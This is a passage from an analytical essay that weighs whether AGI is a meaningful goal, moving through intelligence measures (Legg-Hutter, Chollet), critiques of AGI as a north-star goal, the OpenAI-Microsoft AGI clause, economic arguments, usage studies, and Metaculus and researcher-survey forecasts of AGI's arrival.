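| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |

Neither agent changes between the last two columns. The columns differ in which environment has the shorter description, and that depends on the language used to describe them. Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many to choose from. They argue that the choice hardly matters because any reference machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length. Switching machines therefore changes each complexity by at most a constant, which should be small for reasonable machines.

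That argument works for measuring the complexity of long strings, where a few bits make no difference, but less well for ranking agents, because each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two. In the example above, the ranking reversed even though neither complexity changed by more than two bits.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, a critique of Hutter's own measure, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the problem has no limit. They take any policy that a computer can follow, including "do nothing", and construct a reference machine that gives enormous weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent keeps to the chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If the chosen policy is "do nothing", an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can on that machine. They also construct a machine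 on which AIXI, the best possible agent by the original machine's standard, scores close to zero while other agents score close to one.

Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural. Their result shows that someone has to rule such machines out, but not that sensible choices would produce the same absurd rankings. Nobody has found a principled way to exclude the unnatural machines. One researcher tried to identify the natural ones by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal is to accept only machines that translate easily to and from a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

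Two papers criticize the preference for simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few below that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in a wide range of environments but does not accept Occam's razor as the reason for weighting environments by simplicity.

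This preference for simple environments also means that the measure would be of little use to a hospital. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits can add less than 10^(−30) to an agent's score. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, and any realistic description of a ward would be far longer, so an agent could fail completely on the ward and lose almost nothing. Legg and Hutter's definition gives general intelligence no scope. It also gives it no purpose, because an environment's weight depends on how simple it is, not on whether anybody benefits from success there.

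### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a rival measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He also wanted a definition that could serve as a "North Star" for the field. He objected to the usual practice of comparing people's and machines' skill at particular tasks, because developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so people who play it well must have used their general intelligence to learn it, but a chess program may have no ability beyond chess.

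Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure accounts for the knowledge the system starts with, the experience it receives, how much the new tasks differ from those it has seen before, and the range of tasks. Suppose two programs learn to solve 90% of the puzzles of a new type, one from five examples and the other from five million. If they started with the same knowledge, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, even though both would score the same on a test of skill alone.

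Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards learning, but it does not account for how an agent acquired its abilities. Leike and Hutter observe that a program could score well by memorising a table of what AIXI would do for a certain number of steps, if later rewards counted for little. Chollet would treat such a table as built-in knowledge and give the program little credit for using it.

To put his definition into practice, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to require only basic knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that accumulating training data is a poor way to satisfy such a definition, but warns that the test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, favors the definition but also questions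 whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to learning efficiently.

Chollet's definition comes closer than Legg and Hutter's to what the critics of AGI want, because it measures intelligence over a scope of tasks that the tester must state. But this scope limits only what a test result means, not how anyone may use the system.

Chollet also agrees with Gebru about when to use a narrow test. If people only want a system to do one task as specified, he writes, performance on that task is a "perfectly appropriate" measure of success. He thinks this measure is inadequate for systems that must handle situations their creators did not plan for, such as fully self-driving cars, domestic robots and personal assistants.

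He quotes an earlier version of this argument, made in 1958 by a researcher named Friedberg, about how a machine might translate languages or practise a profession. People would have to either understand these activities exactly enough to tell the machine what to do at each step, or develop machines that did not need such instructions. Machine learning is the second approach. This does not answer Gebru, though, because developers can specify what a system should achieve and still let it learn how, as they do with a speech recogniser.

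Chollet's examples are harder for her to answer, since nobody can list everything a car will meet on the road. But the system in each example still has a purpose. A self-driving car has to carry passengers safely on public roads, and its makers can limit it to certain cities, speeds and weather. It has to adapt within those limits, but it doesn't need to be able to write a legal brief. The examples make a good case for building more adaptable machines, but not for aiming to build one that can do everything.

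### Whether a distant goal helps

Even a precisely defined goal may be a poor guide for research. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that fixed objectives work for modest aims but usually fail for ambitious ones. The steps towards a great discovery tend not to resemble it, so people who pursue only what seems to bring them closer will miss steps they need. A robot that always moves towards the exit of a maze will get stuck in a dead end that points towards the exit. Early electronic computers used vacuum tubes, but an inventor in 1900 who dreamed of a computer would have had no reason to work on them. Stanley and Lehman advise researchers to pursue what is new and interesting, even when nobody knows where it will lead.

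Stanley and Lehman's argument partly supports the scientific defence of AGI, because it opposes requiring researchers to justify every project by its use. On the whole, though, it counts against AGI as the goal of a field, because few objectives are as distant or ambitious. If the argument is right, researchers who judge every result by whether it brings AGI closer will overlook some of the results that matter most.

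The recent history of AI only partly fits this argument. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, while working on translation, and the graphics chips that made such models practical came from the video game market. Neither was an attempt to build AGI. But OpenAI's mission was AGI when it built ever larger models on the transformer, so a distant goal may help people recognise useful work that others did for other reasons.

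### The case against a north-star goal

The most detailed objection from within the research community comes from a position paper by 16 researchers, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of AGI makes it harder for the field to choose good goals by aggravating six obstacles, which they call "traps".

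| Trap | The problem | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal | Media reports that repeat claims about AGI without asking what it means |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts lead to experiments that cannot fail | Researchers who took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
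| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Researchers present a choice about values as a purely technical one | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
| Goal Lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goals researchers pursue | The race for top scores on popular benchmarks |
| Generality Debt | Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about it | Papers that praise generality without defining it |
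| Normalized Exclusion | Affected communities and experts from other fields have no say in the goals | Image recognition that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault that persisted for more than eight years |

Generality Debt bears most directly on AGI. The name comes from "technical debt", the extra work that programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers have meant by generality, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle, and its success on tasks absent from its training. A system can have one of these without the others, so a team that promises only "generality" has not yet decided what to build. The same vagueness affects testing. "Holistic" benchmarks, which are presented as measuring overall ability, are often collections of separate tasks that may not match what users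 need.

The charge of bad science most weakens the comparison with physics. A physicist with a new unified theory has to say what observations would refute it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that many machine-learning papers present a tool and a good score without stating a falsifiable hypothesis, and that others explore a new area and then describe what they found as though they had set out to confirm it. If AGI is a scientific goal, its researchers have to meet scientific standards, but the claim "we are closer to AGI" is hard to refute when AGI has no settled definition.

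The proof about reference machines gives some mathematical support to the charge of presumed neutrality. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid the bias of IQ tests, whose scores reflect somebody's view of which mental skills matter. But to rank agents with their formula, somebody has to choose a reference machine, and that choice determines which environments count most. This seemingly technical choice is like deciding how much of an IQ test should consist of logic puzzles.

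Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state highly specific goals, whether scientific, engineering or social. The field should pursue many goals by many methods and share its computing power more evenly among them. It should also let more people help set the goals, including users, people affected by the results, experts from other disciplines and the workers who label training data.

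Stanley and Lehman's argument supports the second of these recommendations, because a field with many goals is more likely to stumble on useful steps. It fits badly with the first, because researchers lose some of their freedom to follow a result whose use nobody can yet name if every project needs a highly specific goal. The two recommendations are easier to reconcile if researchers must specify what an experiment tests but not where it will lead.

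### Could a better definition rescue the goal?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the opposing view that AGI is a good goal and only needs better definitions. They cite Chollet's work and the "Levels of AGI" scale of Morris and colleagues as serious attempts to provide them. They concede that they cannot rule out efforts that escape the traps while keeping AGI as the goal, but they give three reasons for abandoning it anyway.

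Their first reason is that people want a north star to unite the field behind one vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. This is a good argument against making AGI the field's only or overriding goal. AGI could still be one goal among many, pursued by those who find it interesting, just as some physicists look for a unified theory while most work on something else.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that even a careful definition cannot remove the excitement that now surrounds the term. "Intelligence" and "generality" suggest benefits for every need, which lets interested parties attach hopes and fears to AGI to support their demands for money and power. This claim about how people react to a word is plausible. Their example of what can go wrong is ARC, Chollet's own benchmark. He meant it to correct the habit of chasing scores, but they think media attention has turned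 it into another contest for the top score, and they doubt that its benefits outweigh this harm.

Finally, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be "the support and benefit of human beings". Few people would object, but this goal is no more specific than AGI, and it closely resembles OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity. They answer that established methods exist for checking whether a technology meets the needs of patients, consumers or other groups. Those methods work because they are applied to a particular technology and a particular group, and the overarching goal specifies neither.

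The position paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues relies on examples and on other people's studies. It does not compare research that invokes AGI with similar research that doesn't, so it cannot show how much worse invoking AGI makes research. Such gaps are common in position papers. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) used AI models to classify 191 submissions to two leading conferences, and a human annotator checked the main category. Three-quarters were classed as criticism of existing practice, and only one paper stated what observation would undermine its position. Yang, Li and Liu noted that papers which changed the direction of the field usually gave other researchers something new to build on or test. Chollet's puzzles did this, whereas Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer recommendations.

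### A goal for later

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts AGI as a long-run aim. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he writes that it could change the world but is "maybe not the right near-term goal". He considers large language models, the technology behind chatbots, the wrong route to AGI, technically and morally. He thinks companies should concentrate on specialised tools for science, medicine, technology and education, and gives Google DeepMind and the driverless-car company Waymo as good examples.

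On the day he published this essay, Marcus was among some 30 signatories of the definition from Hendrycks's group that Bender criticised. It describes AGI as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Marcus saw no conflict between the essay and the definition. He rejected definitions based on profits or lost jobs because they don't describe how a mind works, and he valued the new one for dividing cognition into many parts. He also expected better measures to replace its tests, which developers could learn to game. In December 2025, he still thought AGI could bring about the revolution he did not expect from language models, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

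Someone can, like Marcus, want scientists to study general intelligence and still want companies to sell bounded systems. But his evidence for preferring specialised products is weaker than he suggests. He cites a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's NANDA initiative, in which 95% of companies that had tried out AI saw little or no return. In the same study, businesses had far more success with general-purpose chatbots than with AI tools built for a specific task, only about 5% of which reached successful use. Those tools were mostly adapted language models, very different from Waymo's cars, so the figures don't refute him. But a defender of general models could cite them to argue that customers often want one flexible tool because their own work is hard to specify.

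### AGI itself, or hype and money?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that AGI aggravates the six traps, which implies that the traps would exist without it. Research on general intelligence that involved little money or publicity can help show how much AGI contributes. Legg and Hutter worked on their measure at research institutes in Switzerland and Australia, with no product to sell. They encouraged no illusion of consensus, since they opened their paper by saying that nobody really knows what intelligence is. They also did not need the enormous computers that now exclude most universities from leading AI research. But they presented a choice of weights as though it were nearly neutral, and they left open which kinds of generality were worth having. Presumed neutrality and Generality Debt therefore seem to come with the goal itself.

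Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves give several examples of the opposite case, well-funded research with no ambition to build AGI. Image recognition is a bounded task, yet companies released systems that failed Black people. Developers sold predictive policing and automated hiring tools without good evidence that they worked. Teams competed for top scores on single-task benchmarks long before most of them talked about AGI. Exclusion, bad science and the Goal Lottery are thus mainly problems of incentives, and a company that renounced AGI would still face them.

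The goal is hard to separate entirely from the money, because investors are attracted partly by the promise of a machine that can do everything. Nobody could raise billions for a narrow system, such as one that recognises speech in Danish telephone calls. Even so, much of the appeal may come from the name. A laboratory could spend the next decade studying what Chollet calls "skill-acquisition efficiency", run the same experiments it would have run in the name of AGI, and attract much less hype.

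## AGI as a means to automate work and solve other problems

Researchers who want to understand intelligence can leave it to others to find a use for the result, but a company that asks investors for billions of dollars has to tell them what the money is for. AI companies say that AGI would do the work people now do for pay. They also say it would help with nearly everything people want, from curing cancer to slowing climate change, so nobody has to pick a use in advance. If either answer is good, AGI has a purpose even though nobody can list its tasks.

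### Work as the purpose

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the definition can also be read as a statement of purpose, in which AGI is for doing jobs and its customers are whoever now pays people to do them. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic's 2026 prospectus effectively valued this opportunity for investors at $40 trillion, the company's estimate of the value of all the work done by the world's "knowledge workers" in 2025.

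That figure identifies a market, but an engineer couldn't build anything from it. Economic value also has a weakness as a purpose, because it counts only what somebody pays for. By this measure, a program that writes advertisements for luxury watches does more valuable work than one that helps a subsistence farmer save a crop, and looking after a parent at home usually has no value.

The Charter separately promises to use OpenAI's influence over AGI "for the benefit of all". But a machine that outperforms people at their jobs first benefits the employer, who saves a salary. The person who used to earn that salary benefits only if some other mechanism passes on part of the gain. In his April 2026 principles, Altman writes that governments may need to consider "new economic models" so that everyone can share in the prosperity he expects. OpenAI therefore depends on governments for much of the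 benefit that AGI is supposed to bring.

### The $100 billion clause

For several years, OpenAI also had a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording from Microsoft's first investment in 2019, when OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The Charter's definition of AGI was too loose to determine when OpenAI had reached it.

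In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. According to documents OpenAI gave to investors, those profits were about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* added that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit before 2029.

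The companies revised the arrangement twice, as announcements by Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026) set out.

| Terms | Who or what would establish AGI | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft loses its rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | OpenAI stops sharing revenue with Microsoft, whose exclusive rights end. Microsoft can still use models and products until 2032 |
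| April 2026 | Nothing | No change. OpenAI pays a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032 |

The present terms make the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) confirmed that the companies had scrapped it and quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The April terms were still in force in late October, when Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reported that Microsoft had taken in $10 billion from OpenAI in three months. That sum is Microsoft's revenue, perhaps much of it from renting out computers, so it is weak evidence of how near OpenAI ever came to the old profit test.

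The profit test replaced a vague notion with something accountants can measure, but it was a poor test of general intelligence. A very popular video app with little or no intelligence might earn $100 billion, while a machine that found a cure for malaria would earn nothing if the cure were given away. The figure came from the limit on what investors could claim, so it marked the point at which OpenAI could pay them everything it would ever owe them.

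*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) uses the clause as evidence that people define AGI to suit their own economic arrangements, which is plainly right in this case. The clause's history also counts against the Charter, for a different reason. Microsoft's rights originally excluded AGI, which kept the most powerful technology out of an ordinary commercial licence and left OpenAI free to use it for everyone's benefit. Since October 2025, those rights have also covered models built after AGI. The companies have thus removed a contractual difference between AGI and any other product, but OpenAI still describes AGI's purpose in the same words.

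### The Turing Trap

Even if everyone agreed that the purpose of AGI was to do human work, it might be the wrong thing to build. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued this in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He distinguishes machines that imitate workers, and so can replace them, from machines that let workers do things they could not do before. He thinks engineers, managers and governments all favour imitation too much.

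He asks the reader to imagine that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had built robots that could do every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had a life of leisure, but their medicine and transport would have been no better, because the robots would have done only what people already did. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from goods and services that no ancient worker could have supplied.

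Brynjolfsson also worries that automation weakens workers' bargaining power. Workers whose skills are extended by machines are still needed and can demand a share of the output, while those replaced by machines lose that leverage and depend on the generosity of the machines' owners. The trap is that people who have lost their economic power will find it hard to win back a share through politics. He adds that the American tax system worsens the problem by taxing wages more heavily than income from capital, so a firm may replace a worker even when the machine is no better.

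A defender of automation can reply that many jobs are dull or dangerous, and that earlier machines replaced workers without leaving them permanently poor. Tractors and harvesters replaced most farmworkers, but food became cheaper and the farmworkers' children found jobs in factories and offices. This history is only partly reassuring, because the children found those jobs when machines could not do them, and OpenAI defines AGI as a machine that outperforms people at most jobs.

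Brynjolfsson does not oppose all automation, and his argument allows for an AGI that invents things instead of imitating human workers. A machine that designed a new antibiotic, for example, would give doctors a treatment they have never had. AGI's builders promise this kind of invention when they say that the technology will do much more than today's work.

### Intelligence as a means to everything else

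This promise is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

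Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave the company a plan with the same structure, which was to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. Hanna and Bender report that by 2025 he was suggesting that autonomous AI scientists might cure cancer and eliminate all diseases within five to ten years. His best evidence so far is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold shows that AI can speed up science, but because it is a bounded system, it doesn't show that the AI has to be general.

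*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the most detailed accounts of what such a machine would be for. Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise, and instead describes "powerful AI", a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. He likens millions of running copies to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, and he also discusses mental health, poverty, government and the meaning of work.

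None of these three writers sets the reasoning out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. Whatever people want, they can nearly always get more of it, or get it sooner, with more intelligence.
2. AGI would supply intelligence cheaply and in large amounts.
3. If something helps with nearly every end, people have good reason to build it before they choose among those ends.
4. Therefore the builders of AGI do not have to state a particular end.

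Similar arguments are accepted in other areas. Governments fund schools without knowing what pupils will do with arithmetic, and electricity companies supply power without knowing what customers will use it for. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that a rational person wants whatever else they want. His examples include income, liberty and intelligence.

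However, Rawls introduced primary goods to ask how a society should share them. It matters more who has a good when that good serves many ends. He classed intelligence separately, as a natural good, which a society can influence but can't hand out directly like income. AGI would change that, because its owner could sell intelligence by the hour or refuse to sell it.

Step 1 is also more convincing for one person than for everyone together. Suppose two companies are suing each other and both hire an AI lawyer far better than any human one. Each is wise to do so, since it would lose if only the other did. But the companies may then be no closer to winning, and both have to pay for the AI. The same goes for armies, advertisers and candidates for the same job. Amodei accepts this about politics. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace by itself, because it can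 help either side in a conflict.

### Whose ends, and who decides

If AGI is a means to every end, somebody must therefore still choose the ends and settle conflicts between them. OpenAI's latest attempt at an answer is in Altman's principles, which mention AGI only twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter, and emphasise access. Altman writes that either a few companies will hold the power that comes from superintelligence or people will hold it "in a decentralized way". OpenAI prefers decentralisation and wants to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible.

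On this account, users choose the ends and OpenAI supplies the means, much as an electricity company does. Altman promises users very broad latitude, but he can also imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to trade some of their empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. That may be wise, given that he mentions new pathogens as a danger, but OpenAI would then be deciding which of its customers' ends to serve, which an electricity company doesn't do. Altman says that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to AI laboratories, but he doesn't name the decisions or the processes.

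Access to AGI may also be worth less than it sounds. Hanna and Bender criticize Altman's idea of a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a small share of access to AGI instead of receiving a basic income. They object that being able to direct a large computer would not meet a person's needs. Someone who needs a flat could perhaps sell their share to pay rent. The share would then work like a basic income that rose and fell with the price of computing.

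Deciding how much to spend on AGI is even harder, because a means to every end has no natural budget. A council can compare the price of a bridge with the time it will save. Someone who values AGI at $1,000 trillion can justify spending $10 trillion on a 1% chance of getting it, and can justify spending more by assigning AGI a higher value. Mint reports that Anthropic has already committed to more than $475 billion of computing capacity over seven to ten years, and that OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion by 2030.

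The AI Now Institute made this complaint in a June 2025 report, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". The institute argues that AGI is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other means and even over other ends. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concern about data centre emissions because people are not organised to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. By that reasoning, climate change becomes a reason to build more data centres, even though their emissions contribute to it.

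The report also points out that earlier enthusiasts for technical fixes had to show how their technology would solve the problem in question, whereas promoters of AGI often say only that it will transform everything. That earlier standard is a good test, and Amodei does better on it than Schmidt. He names the obstacles in biology and explains which of them he expects AI to remove, so a biologist can disagree with him point by point. AI Now's criticism therefore applies to a common way of invoking AGI, but it does not refute every claim about what AGI could do.

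AI Now also objects that presenting AGI as the solution to a problem makes AI engineers the experts on it, even when other people may understand it better. If a shortage of nurses comes from low pay and night shifts, for example, nurses probably know more about it than AI engineers do.

### Problems that persist for other reasons

Critics of the instrumental argument make this point most forcefully about hunger and climate change. Governments already know that burning less coal would slow global warming. AI Now says the response lacks political will, cooperation between countries, and material support for people who have to rebuild or leave their homes. Hunger looks similar. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starved in the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed millions, because the price of rice rose far beyond their wages. By his figures, the food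 supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Other scholars dispute his crop figures, but few now think that food shortages alone explain every famine.

The best reply is that inventions change what politics has to achieve. The price of electricity from new solar farms fell by almost 90% between 2009 and 2019, and a government that would never have asked voters to pay more for clean power may support it if it lowers their bills. Smallpox persisted for centuries even though everyone wanted to be rid of it, and political will could not have ended it without a vaccine. But the vaccine existed for more than 150 years before the world organised the campaign that eradicated the disease.

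Amodei tries to make this more precise. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more field. He proposes asking the same about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence would add if everything else stayed the same, including the speed of the physical world, the supply of data, and human laws and habits. When one of these factors limits a project, more intelligence adds little.

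Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory research and six years of trials on patients. If AI made the research ten times faster, the whole project would shrink from 10 years to 6.4. Even if the research took no time, the project would still take six years, because doctors have to wait to see how the drug affects patients. Reducing the time further would require shorter trials, perhaps using an earlier sign in the blood that the drug works. It would take intelligence to find such a sign, and also evidence and trust to get a regulator to accept it.

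This way of thinking weakens step 1 but does not refute it. More intelligence helps with most ends, but the benefit ranges from enormous to negligible, depending on what else is in short supply. Amodei is more confident that AI can invent technologies than that it can address inequality and economic growth, where human constraints matter more. Because the benefit varies this much, a builder who wants to justify the cost has to say which ends they are pursuing, so step 4 fails.

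Good's machine could work on the obstacles too, perhaps by designing cheaper trials or finding a climate treaty that every country would sign. But such a treaty may not exist, and if one does, governments still have to want it more than what they would give up. Good himself limited his claim to inventions. He did at least name a fairly definite goal when he opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early.

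### What people use present models for

Companies often answer questions about purpose by pointing to their customers. Hundreds of millions of people have found uses for general-purpose models, and the companies have studied those uses.

The largest study of a single AI product is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They drew a random sample of more than a million conversations from May 2024 to the middle of 2025, left out business accounts and users under 18, and had AI models classify the messages so that no person read them. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and computer programming about 4%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% within a year.

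Anthropic's studies of how people use its own model, Claude, had different results. Its September 2025 *Economic Index* report covered a million conversations from one week in August, and 36% of them concerned computing and mathematics, mainly programming. People handed a task over to Claude in 49% of conversations, and worked through it with Claude or learned from it in 47%. Businesses that built Claude into their own software handed tasks over in 77% of their use. A January 2026 report, using data from the previous November, found that working with Claude was again more common among ordinary users than handing tasks over, by 52% to 45%.

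These figures are relevant to Brynjolfsson's warning because they show the same model serving as both a substitute for workers and an aid to them, depending on who buys it and how. They can't show what happened to anyone's job, because someone who hands Claude a dull report may spend the afternoon on better work, while learning from Claude may lead one person to do the work of two colleagues.

Counts of conversations also don't show how much people benefit from them. The purpose of writing code is to produce software that somebody uses, and a programmer who writes twice as much code with Claude may not release twice as many useful programs. Reviewing, testing and deciding what to build can hold a project up, as the trials do in the drug example.

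Uses that people discover after release can become purposes. When Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, his assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Surgeons, printers and supermarkets later found uses for lasers. Each type of laser then had a definite purpose, and manufacturers could build and test one for eye surgery to standards that wouldn't apply to a checkout scanner. But surgery was the purpose of those later lasers, not of the one Maiman built.

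General-purpose models are in much the same position. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a proof has a purpose, and so does a firm that uses Claude to convert old code. These uses are a good reason to keep such models and to test them on those tasks. They give less reason to build AGI, because people already do these things with models that fall short of most definitions of it. The most popular uses in OpenAI's own study were getting advice, information and help with writing, which do not obviously require a machine that outperforms people at most paid work.

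In shares of use, a recipe and a research idea each count as one conversation, so a few hours of a model's work on a successful cancer drug would barely change the figures. Hassabis and Amodei could fairly say that the value they promise would not show up in such statistics. They would then be defending AGI by what it is going to do for medicine, a particular goal, and doctors and patients could ask them how a general machine would achieve it and what the machine would have to do.

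## AGI as an event to forecast

Hassabis and Amodei want AGI for the good it would do, but people can forecast its arrival without having a reason to want it. Seismologists estimate the chance of a large earthquake under San Francisco, and the city uses the estimate to decide how strong its buildings should be, even though earthquakes have no purpose. Many people use "AGI" in the same way, as a name for a change that governments, schools and workers would like to foresee. The complaint that AGI has no purpose is irrelevant to this use of the term.

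Forecasters do need resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance for when a question counts as answered. The forecast "There will be a big earthquake" can't turn out wrong until someone specifies a magnitude, a place and a date. Forecasts about AGI need similarly specific criteria, and several groups have tried to write them.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and the site combines their answers. Its easier question on AGI, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass four tests:

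- converse in writing well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges mistake for a person;
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to;
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten SAT papers in training;
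- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game, so four separate programs joined together would not qualify.

Metaculus's harder question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a system to hold a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, score highly on a broad examination of expert knowledge and a set of programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. Metaculus first called this an "Artificial General Intelligence system" and later just a "general AI system". The question's background text opened by describing what "the goal" of AI research had been since the field began, so even this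 question began by presenting AGI as a goal.

These conditions are far more exact than OpenAI's definition, but they are also hard to test. The Loebner contest no longer takes place, and companies train their models on so much of the internet that they could hardly prove a model had seen fewer than ten SAT papers. A system might therefore have all the abilities the question was meant to capture and still not resolve it, because nobody had run the tests under the right conditions. This may help explain why the forecast for weakly general AI moved later even though AI had progressed rapidly. The median date was once 19 April 2027, but by 26 July 2026 Metaculus's list of questions showed 23 August 2028.

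The median forecast for the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was July 2032 in an earlier reading and October 2032 in the July 2026 list. The knowledge and programming conditions are now fairly easy for leading models, so the date probably depends mostly on the conversation and robot conditions. A forecaster who expects AI to do all office work by 2029 could still answer 2035 because the question also requires a robot to assemble a model Ferrari.

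Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the question with the same conditions, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which has shown an expected date in 2036. Some of the difference may arise because Metaculus reports a median, while Manifold reports an average, which a small chance of a very late date pulls upwards. In another small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on the conditions being too weak. Its creator worried that a rigid system unable to develop new skills might pass. That market resolves according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, which brings back the vagueness the conditions were supposed to remove.

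### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about two similar-sounding events. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", occurs when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, "full automation of labor", occurs when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

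*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged forecast reached 50% in 2047 for AI that could do every task and in 2116 for AI that could do every occupation.

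An occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do every task in 2047, it is hard to see why any occupation would remain beyond them for another 69 years. Different random groups answered the two questions, so no respondent had to hold both views, but random groups of this size should not differ that much about nearly the same event.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes but do not know which is right. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, a category that includes their own work. Thinking about specific jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every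 task" did not. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

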